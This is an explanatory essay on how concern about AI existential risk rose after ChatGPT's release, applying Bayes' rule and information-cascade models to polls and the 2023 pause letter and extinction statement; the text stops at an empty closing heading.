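# Evidence, attention and imitation in the rise of concern about AI risk after ChatGPT

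## How concern about AI risk rose after ChatGPT

Concern about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) rose sharply in the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Before then, the idea that AI might wipe out humanity or escape human control was common among science fiction writers but had only a small following among researchers and philosophers. Within twelve months of the release, hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a public warning about extinction, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed on a text that mentions catastrophic harm.

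An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is a broader category that also includes disasters humanity would recover from, such as a cyberattack that killed a hundred thousand people. A government that signed a text about catastrophic harm in 2023 may therefore have held no view on extinction.

Concern about AI risk predates ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) that predictions of doom from AI were not new, but that the public had recently become much more aware of tools such as ChatGPT. Press coverage of AI had also grown before ChatGPT. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) reviewed earlier studies of the news in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* and found that most date the first big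 increase in coverage to about 2014–2016.

### Chronology, November 2022 to November 2023

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". The company had finished training the underlying model, from its GPT-3.5 series, early that year, as OpenAI (2022) stated in the launch post.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI announced a stronger model, GPT-4, in a post that Willison (2023) logged on his weblog the same day. In OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the company reported a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.
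- 22 March 2023: This is the date on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter in which a nonprofit and its co-signers asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others co-signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).
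- 1 May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which these systems rest, announced that he had left Google. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer, as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced.
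- 1–2 November 2023: The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the first day the UK government (2023) announced an agreement between 28 countries and the European Union, and the text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

A sceptical philosopher wrote in The Conversation in 2023 that worries had peaked in May, with the extinction statement. That may have been a fair description of that summer, but it looks weaker now as a general claim, since AI had become a significant issue in the American midterm campaign by October 2026. But whether concern peaked in May 2023, or has peaked at all, depends a good deal on what counts as concern.

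### Four things called concern

The word "concern" covers attention to the risk, belief that the risk is likely, public expression of that belief, and the priority that people give to acting on it. These often don't rise and fall together, and much of the disagreement about 2023 comes from people who measure one and draw conclusions about another.

Attention is the easiest to count. Ryazanov and his co-authors collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch, and found that media attention rose tenfold. They gathered the articles through Google searches and acknowledge signs that Google favours recent results, so the true increase may be somewhat smaller. The figure also covers attention to AI in general, not specifically to its dangers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles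 about AI in the Swedish press increased markedly after the launch, but articles about long-term risk increased only modestly, and most of the articles made no argument about risk.

Attention can also rise without a change in belief. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 62% of American voters said that AI could get out of control and endanger the future of humankind. The share was roughly the same in August 2025, before the midterm campaign, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The question asks only what could happen, so a voter who moved from "barely possible" to "quite likely" would have given the same answer both times. Still, if the subject's new prominence had persuaded many doubters, the share should have risen.

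Public expression of concern can change even when beliefs don't, because people keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with what they think. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that the extinction statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). By his account, those leaders became more open about their concerns on 30 May 2023 but did not change their beliefs. Hendrycks organised the statement and had an interest in presenting it as a sign of wider concern, so his account alone isn't enough to establish this.

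In polls by the think tank Rethink Priorities, reported in *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), 59% of American adults agreed with the extinction statement, while only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. These answers are consistent, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent can sensibly want governments to work on it. The same gap may well persist. About eight in ten American adults call it highly important that their government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), compared with the 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The two polls asked different populations different questions, so they are only loosely comparable.

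### Three explanations of the rise

The simplest explanation is that new systems did things many observers had not expected to see for decades, and those observers revised their opinions. Hinton said he had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but by May 2023 he no longer thought so. Revising an opinion in proportion to the evidence is called updating.

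Learning need not push everyone in the same direction. The philosopher in The Conversation looked at the same generation of systems, judged them far from able to plan and carry out anything catastrophic, and called the fears overblown. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 contains material for both sides: besides the exam results, the company reported that it had cut the model's tendency to answer requests for disallowed content by 82% compared with GPT-3.5, which a reader might take as evidence that developers can control what they build. (The same post concedes that users could still get around the safeguards.)

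A less flattering explanation is that concern rose because AI became more prominent and because people imitated one another. A salience shock is a sudden event that makes a subject prominent in people's minds, whether or not it carries new information, and each person can react to it alone. Herding occurs when people's behaviour converges because they observe one another. It can be rational, as when a diner picks the fuller of two unknown restaurants. When a belief spreads through exposure to people who hold it, without matching new evidence, the usual term is social contagion.

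Commentators were offering versions of this explanation at the time. Two days after Hinton's announcement, *Heed the warning signs?* (2023) in The Christian Science Monitor described sounding alarms about AI as "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era". The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant argued that apocalyptic talk was useful marketing for someone in the position of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saw the extinction statement as a distraction from the industry's present practices, such as data theft and energy use. If Merchant and Bender are right about motive, some of the people who voiced concern in 2023 had little belief in what they said, but that would not settle what their audience came to believe, or why.

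The remaining possibility is that people voiced what they already thought. Social scientists use the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one doesn't hold because of social pressure. Staying silent for fear of the consequences is a related but milder behavior. The preamble to the extinction statement explicitly appeals to this idea: "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" (quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The reading list at the end of the pause letter is also consistent with this explanation. It includes Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 paper on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, so at least some people had made the case in print before ChatGPT existed.

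The three explanations are compatible, and Hinton's departure is an instance of all of them. He changed his mind about how soon powerful machines might arrive and left his employer to speak freely. His departure then became a news story that other people could notice and follow. The mechanisms probably reinforced one another across society in much the same way, as a surprising product drew attention and that attention made it less awkward to voice concern.

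The right mixture of explanations may also differ from group to group. ChatGPT gave most members of the public their first conversation with a fluent machine, which was real evidence for anyone who had assumed that such machines did not exist. OpenAI's staff had had the model for months, but its popularity surprised them. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and OpenAI's president then reported a million within five days. Machine-learning researchers outside the company were somewhere between the public and OpenAI's staff, since they could have read about the earlier models. Forecasters, who put numerical probabilities on future events and check them afterwards, may already have expected some of the progress. An editor can commission ten times as many articles about AI because readers want them,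 without changing their own opinion of the risk.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Saying that people "learned something" is vague until there is a standard for how much a given observation ought to change a mind. Bayes' rule supplies one, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

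posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is how strongly someone believes a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is how strongly they believe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false, or P(E | H) divided by P(E | not H), where H is the claim and E is the evidence.

Suppose that someone gives a 20% probability to the claim that machines able to do most office work will arrive within twenty years. Then a program passes a hard professional exam. This person thinks that such a result had a 60% chance of turning up by now if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, the odds go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 3/7, or about 43%. (All the numbers are invented for the illustration.)

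An observation can astonish everybody and still be equally probable on either view, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody should change their beliefs. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, which was astonishing, but this bears much more directly on the demand for chatbots than on whether a future system might escape control. The rule also explains why one event can justify different changes in belief for different people. Someone inside OpenAI who had watched the model work for months was certain to see the same abilities in the released product, whatever the truth about the next twenty years, so for that person those abilities had a ratio of 1 on launch day.

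An estimate of existential risk also depends on how dangerous such machines would be. If the person in the example thinks their arrival would bring a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, and that the risk is negligible otherwise, the exam result raises the overall estimate from 2% to about 4.3%. The estimate more than doubles but remains low, and the exam result gives anyone who disputes the 10% figure no reason to change their mind about it.

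We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one piece does not change the probability of another. Suppose the person now hears of a second result, from a different laboratory and on a different kind of task, again with a ratio of 3. The odds become 9 to 4 and the probability about 69%. But if the second report comes from a colleague who only read about the first exam in the newspaper, it adds nothing to what the person already knows, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 43%. Most real cases fall between these two, because people who work in the same field read the same papers and talk to one another, but also know things that their colleagues do not.

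Roose reported that the organisers of the extinction statement first shared it with a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the large laboratories, where some employees signed. Anyone who treats the 350 or so signatures as independent pieces of evidence will therefore multiply the odds far too many times. A signature that only imitates an earlier one has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that AI might cause extinction.

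## How an information cascade forms and breaks

An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which each person rationally follows earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Because these choices don't depend on that evidence, they give later observers no new information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the idea independently. In both models, people want only to choose correctly, with no fear of disagreeing or pleasure in fitting in, and they treat other people's choices as evidence. The group can still settle on the wrong answer even when its members together hold ample evidence for the right one.

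Banerjee illustrates this with two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts 51% confident that A is better, and each of 100 diners also has a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A happens to arrive first and chooses A. The next diner's tip for B cancels the tip for A that she infers from his choice, so she falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the diner after her learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him, so all 100 people eat at A.

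### Why two matching choices are enough

The model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch has the same structure. People decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something, with even starting odds that adopting is right. Each person receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that points to the right choice with probability p, where p is more than one half. The signals are independent given which choice is right. Everyone sees all the earlier choices but none of the earlier signals. A person who finds the two options equally likely to be right tosses a coin.

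Suppose p = 0.7. A signal in favour of adopting then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a signal against has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

Ann chooses first and can only follow her signal, so her choice reveals it. Suppose she adopts. If Bob's signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If his signal is unfavourable, it exactly cancels Ann's and he tosses a coin. When adopting is right, the probability that both adopt is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. When adopting is wrong, it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. The same reasoning gives the other outcomes:

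| Choices of Ann and Bob | If adopting is right | If adopting is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| One adopts, one rejects | 21% | 21% |
| Both reject | 19.5% | 59.5% |

Carol now sees two adoptions, with a joint likelihood ratio of 0.595/0.195, or about 3.05. If her own signal is unfavourable, she multiplies 3.05 by 0.43 and gets odds of about 1.31 to 1, which is a 57% probability that adopting is right. So she adopts against her own evidence. She would also have adopted with a favourable signal, so her choice reveals nothing about her signal. Dan, who comes next, can therefore learn only from Ann's and Bob's choices, just as Carol did, and he also adopts, as does everybody after him.

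The same result holds for any p above one half, not only 0.7, because Carol's odds after two adoptions and an unfavourable signal of her own are (1 + p)/(2 − p), which is then greater than 1. Two rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If Ann and Bob choose differently, Carol can infer that their signals were opposed, and she decides as though she were first.

### How often the crowd is wrong

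Because a split sends everyone back to the beginning, the probability that a correct cascade eventually forms is a simple sum. It can form after two people, or after one split and two more people, and so on: 0.595 + 0.21 × 0.595 + 0.21² × 0.595 and onwards, which adds up to 0.595/(1 − 0.21), or about 75%. The remaining 25% or so is the probability that everyone ends up following a wrong choice. For a general p, the two terms are p(1 + p)/2 and 1 − p + p², so the cascade is right with probability

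p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

A cascade is almost certain to start eventually. At p = 0.7, the probability that none has started after ten people is 0.21⁵, or about 4 in 10,000.

Anyone who used only their own signal would be right 70% of the time, so watching any number of predecessors adds only about five percentage points. A majority vote among three people who decided independently would be right 78% of the time, which is better than a cascade of ten thousand. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), shows that whatever the quality of the signals, people who see only others' choices get less than half of the improvement in accuracy that they would get by seeing everyone's evidence.

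An outsider can use the same arithmetic to decide how much weight to give a crowd. If ten people each followed an independent signal and all chose to adopt, their choices would have a combined likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, which would take someone from 20% to more than 99.9%. But in the model, once Ann and Bob have adopted, the other eight are certain to follow whether adopting is right or wrong. Each of those eight choices has a ratio of 1, so all ten together have the ratio of the first two, which is about 3. The whole cascade is therefore about as strong as the evidence from the single exam result in the earlier example.

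The figure of 3 assumes that people break ties by tossing a coin. If they instead break ties in favour of their own signal, two matching choices reveal two matching signals. The ratio then rises to 5.4, still far below 4,800, and the cascade is right about 84% of the time.

The outcome also depends on the order in which people choose. Two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones lead everyone to adopt, while the same four signals in the opposite order lead everyone to reject. Bikhchandani and his co-authors cite an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) as evidence that early choices can matter this much outside the model. Separate groups of people downloaded songs and could see which songs earlier members of their own group had chosen, and the popularity rankings in the different groups were only weakly correlated.

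### Public evidence and better-informed latecomers

People in a cascade are only slightly more confident than one person's evidence would make them, so a little contrary evidence can reverse the cascade however many people have joined it. Suppose that ten thousand people have adopted and someone then publishes a single unfavourable finding, no more reliable than one private signal. The public odds fall from 3.05 to 1.31. The next person to receive an unfavourable private signal now has odds of 0.56 and rejects. If the person after that also has an unfavourable signal, the second rejection in a row lowers the public odds to 0.24, and everybody rejects from then on. The figures would be the same if only ten people had adopted beforehand.

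Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can break a cascade. At p = 0.7, people go back to following their own signals if they think there is more than about a 21% chance that the question has been reset, so that adopting is once again equally likely to be right or wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues proposed in 1992 that this is how fads arise, and that behaviour can change more often than the facts do.

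ChatGPT could have had this effect on a cascade of dismissal. If many people before 2022 shrugged off AI risk mainly because others did, modest public evidence would have been enough to make them rely on their own judgement again. The model can explain why people ignored a risk as well as why they later worried about it. This fragility also distinguishes information cascades from explanations based on social pressure, such as threshold models and availability cascades, in which a crowd usually becomes harder to dislodge as it grows.

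Public evidence is less helpful when it arrives before anyone has chosen. If an announcement slightly more accurate than a private signal comes before Ann's choice, she will follow it, and so will everyone else. The crowd is then right about 70% of the time instead of 75%, because nobody's choice reveals their private evidence.

An expert can also break a cascade. At p = 0.7, someone who arrives late with a signal that is right more than 75.3% of the time should trust it over the crowd. If an expert whose signal is 90% accurate rejects, the odds that adopting is right drop from 3.05 to 0.34, and other people will follow the expert even when their own signals favour adopting. An expert who chooses first does much less good, because everyone defers and the crowd learns only what the expert knew. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, judges voted from most junior to most senior,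 and Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their review that some courts today, including those of the US Navy, do something similar.

All this assumes that people can recognise an expert. Sometimes they can infer expertise from dissent. In a model by Callander and Hörner (2009), described in the review, a person who rejects a restaurant after two tourists have chosen it is probably a local, so later arrivals may do better to follow the minority.

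### Stronger signals and more informative answers

In the worked example, no single person can have evidence stronger than a ratio of 2.33. This limit allows a cascade to start, because once the crowd's odds exceed it, no private signal can outweigh them. Smith and Sørensen (2000) proved that if signals are "unbounded", meaning there is no such limit, people eventually settle on the right answer, because someone will receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any mistaken crowd. Each additional person who conforms is also weak evidence that no one has received such a contrary signal.

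It isn't clear how reassuring this theorem is. Convergence can be extremely slow, and according to the review, no data could distinguish very rare decisive signals from signals that don't exist. The result also fails if private evidence takes any money or effort to obtain. In the simple model, Bob has no reason to pay a penny for a signal, because at most it would leave him indifferent. He and everyone else copy Ann, so a crowd of any size acts on one person's evidence. Forming an independent view of AI risk takes at least days of reading, so this may be the most realistic of these weaknesses.

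A more practical remedy is to let people give finer answers than yes or no, such as probabilities. Ann would then say 70%. Bob would say about 84% if his signal agrees with hers and 50% if it doesn't, so Carol can work out both signals. As long as everyone reasons correctly and reports honestly, ten stated probabilities can convey all ten signals, and no cascade starts.

But adding just a few options may not help. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who choose a number between 0 and 1 and incur a loss equal to the square of its distance from the truth. With p = 0.7 and only the options 0, ½ and 1, Ann chooses ½ whatever her signal is, because her expected loss is 0.25 there and 0.3 if she follows the signal. Everyone copies her and nobody learns anything. Moving from three options to five cuts the eventual crowd's typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But if the signals are only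 51% accurate, 49 options work no better than three.

Letting people act by degrees also does less to prevent herds when they can choose when to act. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, accept that herds vanish from the basic model when investors can invest any amount. They argue that herds return once investors can also decide when to invest, because investors then have a reason to wait and see what others do. The review describes a related model by Zhang (1997) in which everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then all the others follow at once. A sudden rush of agreement may therefore rest on only one person's evidence, though shared news could also cause it.

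Publishing reasons works better still, at least in principle. If everyone could see all the earlier signals, evidence would accumulate without limit and the crowd would almost surely end up right. With partial disclosure, such as when each person learns the private signal of the person immediately before them, wrong cascades can still form and last forever. People who explain their opinions often give only one or two of their reasons, so ordinary discussion is probably closer to partial disclosure than to full disclosure.

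Cascades also depend on whether people can see refusals. Anyone can find out how many people bought a particular car, but not how many considered it and decided against it. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), whose model the review summarises, found that a cascade of rejection cannot start when people see only the number of adopters and don't know how many people decided before them. In a large population, a cascade of adoption is then certain to form, whether or not adopting is right. This asymmetry disappears if people have some idea of how late they are deciding, because a low count after a long time suggests that many others have declined.

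### Naive herding

Everyone in a true cascade understands how little the crowd knows. Carol adopts at 57% confidence and would readily change her mind. In naive herding, by contrast, people treat copied opinions as independent, a mistake that psychologists and economists call correlation neglect or redundancy neglect. Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled an extreme version in which each person assumes that all predecessors acted only on their private evidence.

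Naive observers who saw ten identical choices would think they had seen ten signals, and would put the odds at 4,800 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. A contrary public finding that would break a rational cascade would only lower their odds to about 2,050 to 1. Unlike a rational cascade, which stays as fragile as when it began, a naive herd becomes harder to break over time because each new follower makes its members more certain.

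Naive herding persists even when people state exact probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob have favourable signals and everyone after them has an unfavourable one. Ann says 70%, and Bob, who counts her signal and his own, says 84%. Carol should say 70%, because she knows of two signals for and one against. But if she treats Bob's 84% as resting entirely on his own evidence, she counts Ann's signal twice and says 84%. Dan makes the same mistake with all three of them and says 97%, although the four signals cancel and he should say 50%. The fifth person says 99.9% and should say 30%. Stated confidence has risen from 84% to 99.9% after three unfavourable signals in a row.

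Most people are probably somewhere between Carol in the rational model and Carol in this one. In a model by Bohren (2016), which Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss, some people see what others did before them and the rest decide alone, and nobody can tell which is which. If people have a roughly accurate idea of how common copying is, the independent deciders eventually correct any mistake. If people underestimate copying, they can become sure of the wrong answer. If they overestimate it, a few dissenters are enough to make everyone doubt, and opinion never settles. Anyone who dismisses a consensus as a herd risks this last error, because assuming that others only copy means ignoring the evidence behind their choices.

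### What people do in the laboratory

The classic test of the model is an experiment by Anderson and Holt (1997) with two urns. One contained two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other contained one "a" and two "b". The experimenters chose an urn at random, and participants took turns to draw a ball from it in private and guess aloud which urn it came from. Each draw was a private signal with p = 2/3. Later participants heard the earlier guesses but did not see the draws. Cascades appeared in 41 of 56 rounds, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

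This shows that cascades can happen, but not that the people in them reason as the model assumes. A participant who only counts earlier guesses will also follow two matching ones, even when the ball they drew suggests the opposite. The number of cascades also doesn't measure how often people follow others when they should.

Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* For each situation, he estimated how often a participant's own signal was wrong, given the earlier choices, and compared this with what participants did. When following others would have paid better, most participants stuck with their own signal. On average, they abandoned it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a person with correct expectations would switch at anything above 1 to 1.

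The bias is probably real but smaller than this. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from each experiment's results, although the experimenters had set it and told the participants what it was. They repeated the analysis with the true values on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in the original analysis, and switched when the probability that their own signal was wrong reached about 61%, compared with 68%. The mistakes lost participants fairly little, since they still earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought them in those cases. I find the correction persuasive, because chance variation in a small experiment can make an accurate signal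 look inaccurate.

Other experiments have found that people follow others too much. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, gave some participants signals that were right 18 times out of 21 and let them watch guesses by people whose signals were right only 14 times out of 21. The better-informed participants should never have followed the crowd, but on average they did so once guesses that contradicted their own signals outnumbered the others by four or more. They would have earned more if they had seen no guesses. Participants with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake and relied on them too much. These results count against the hope that experts who arrive late will break a cascade, because the better-informed participants lost the most money by following a large majority.

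March and Ziegelmeyer also describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015) in which the rational response to some earlier choices was to move away from them. Participants instead imitated too much, and the results were strong evidence of redundancy neglect. People therefore seem to give too little weight to the opinions of a few others and too much to the opinions of many, at least when the many have been listening to one another.

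### How common strict cascades are

In a strict cascade, private evidence no longer affects anyone's choice. The experiments suggest that this is uncommon, even in a setting built to produce it. If a good share of participants stick with their own signals when they should copy earlier choices, their choices still inform everyone who comes later, and wrong cascades have more chances to break.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose again that p = 0.7, that Ann and Bob both act on their own signals, and that each later person with a contrary signal follows the crowd 60% of the time, as in the corrected analysis by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues. Each later adoption then has a probability of 0.88 if adopting is right and 0.72 if it is wrong, a ratio of about 1.22. Ten adoptions in a row, including Ann's and Bob's, have a combined ratio of about 27. With Weizsäcker's original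 44%, it is about 67. Both are far above the 3 of a strict cascade and far below the 4,800 of ten independent judgements. People probably conform more as a run gets longer, so the later choices are likely to be weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

The participants in these experiments knew how accurate their signals were, and the signals were independent. People forming a view about AI have neither advantage. Their private evidence often overlaps, which makes their agreement weaker evidence even if nobody copies anybody. But unlike the participants, who each saw one ball and made one guess, many of them can publish their reasons or state a probability, and they can revise their opinions when a new system appears.

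## The open letters of 2023 and what a signature shows

In laboratory experiments on information cascades, the experimenters know what each participant saw before guessing, but nobody knows what each signer of the 2023 open letters had seen before signing. Outsiders have to use the letters' wording, the names and what some signers later said about their reasons to judge how much evidence the signatures provide.

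The Future of Life Institute put several worries into the pause letter. It asked whether people should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood the public with propaganda. It called on laboratories to spend the six-month pause agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would oversee, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. It also proposed policies such as new regulators, liability for harm from AI and public funding for safety research. Someone could sign the letter because of any one of these worries or proposals.

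The extinction statement is one 22-word sentence. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" but proposes no remedy. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and what to do about them, and that listing 30 interventions would have diluted the message.

### How the organisers gathered the names

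Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute privately approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. It also let anyone add a name through a public form. The text leaked on social media before the institute was ready, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. The institute then improved its checks.

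By 31 March the institute had counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, but few people from the leading AI laboratories had signed. Struckman and Kupiec reported a total of more than 50,000 signatures within two months, whereas the letter's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The removal of false names may explain the difference.

The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. They included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, the scientists behind AlphaGo and every version of GPT, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but no leader of Meta.

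### Checking the letters against the cascade model

An information cascade needs people to choose in sequence, see earlier choices, have only a few options and keep their reasons to themselves. The two letters meet most of these conditions:

| Condition | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| People choose in sequence | Holds: private invitations began weeks before publication | Holds: a few prominent experts saw it before the laboratories did |
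| Later signers see earlier names | Holds after publication, largely unknown before | Holds after publication, unknown before |
| The act is yes or no | Holds | Holds |
| Reasons stay hidden | Holds for most signers | Holds for most signers |

It matters that signing was a yes-or-no choice, because nobody could sign at 5% confidence or sign only the part of the pause letter about jobs.

The most important unknown is how much the early signers knew about who else had signed. Roose's account gives the order in which people received the extinction statement, but it doesn't establish whether the organisers told laboratory employees that Hinton had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it had the potential for public impact "given the main signatories", so he probably knew some of the names before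 signing. Their questionnaire also asked when and how people had first heard of the letter, but they don't report the answers.

Baeza-Yates thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. The famous names persuaded him only that people would notice it, whereas Carol in the cascade model takes earlier choices as evidence of which choice is right. His decision was herding in the broad sense, because other people's choices affected it, but he did not defer to anyone's judgement about AI. The cascade model assumes that people want only to choose correctly, so it fits poorly when they sign to be heard.

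A list of signatories also leaves out the people who refused. Getting 350 signatures from 400 people is much stronger evidence of agreement than getting 350 from 10,000, but the list would look the same. Neither organiser appears to have published how many people it asked. Reporters noticed only the most prominent absences, such as that of Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

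The published signatures on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* were meant partly to influence people who had not yet spoken. One aim stated in the preamble was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The announcement post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope that the signatures would bring the subject into the Overton window, the range of views that people can discuss without seeming extreme.

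This makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety presented the statement as affirming public sentiment and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. If some of those Americans had become worried because they heard about the pause letter, their answers partly reflected expert opinion, and the poll was not independent support for it.

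### Why people signed the pause letter

The best evidence about the signers' reasons comes from Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories associated with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 signatories, and others filled in a questionnaire. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

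Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority also did not envision the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter, though Struckman and Kupiec don't give a figure. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

They did share a belief that AI development was moving too fast. Some hoped a public statement would influence the companies. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Others wanted to attract the attention of regulators or the public. The signatories' worries included misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots, the concentration of power in a few companies and the release of systems that nobody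 understood. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

This was a course paper without peer review, and Struckman and Kupiec describe their sample as small and biased. Three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute, and signers who disagreed with parts of the letter may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The study can't be used to estimate what proportion of signatories feared extinction. But even an unrepresentative sample can show that well-informed people signed for other reasons, and the variety of reasons among so few respondents suggests that this was common.

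Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of the researchers who fear extinction would sign the pause letter if asked, and so would 30% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of a signature is then 50/30, or about 1.67. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a researcher feared extinction would raise it to only 29% after learning that the researcher had signed. The signature is also only evidence of what the signer believes, so an outsider still has to decide how much evidence that belief provides about AI.

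Signing the extinction statement did not always mean believing that AI posed a risk of human extinction, although the statement is about little else. Two days after it was published, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but did not believe AI posed that risk. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and thought society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He was surprised by headlines in which experts warned of extinction, and admitted that he should have paid attention to that word in the statement.

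One signatory's misreading is weak evidence about how the other 350 or so read the statement. Still, the statement is about what should be a priority, so someone could agree with it while assigning almost any probability above zero to extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. Schneier agreed with them. The three had not surveyed the signatories, so their claim is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the statement's wording.

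### When more believers add no evidence

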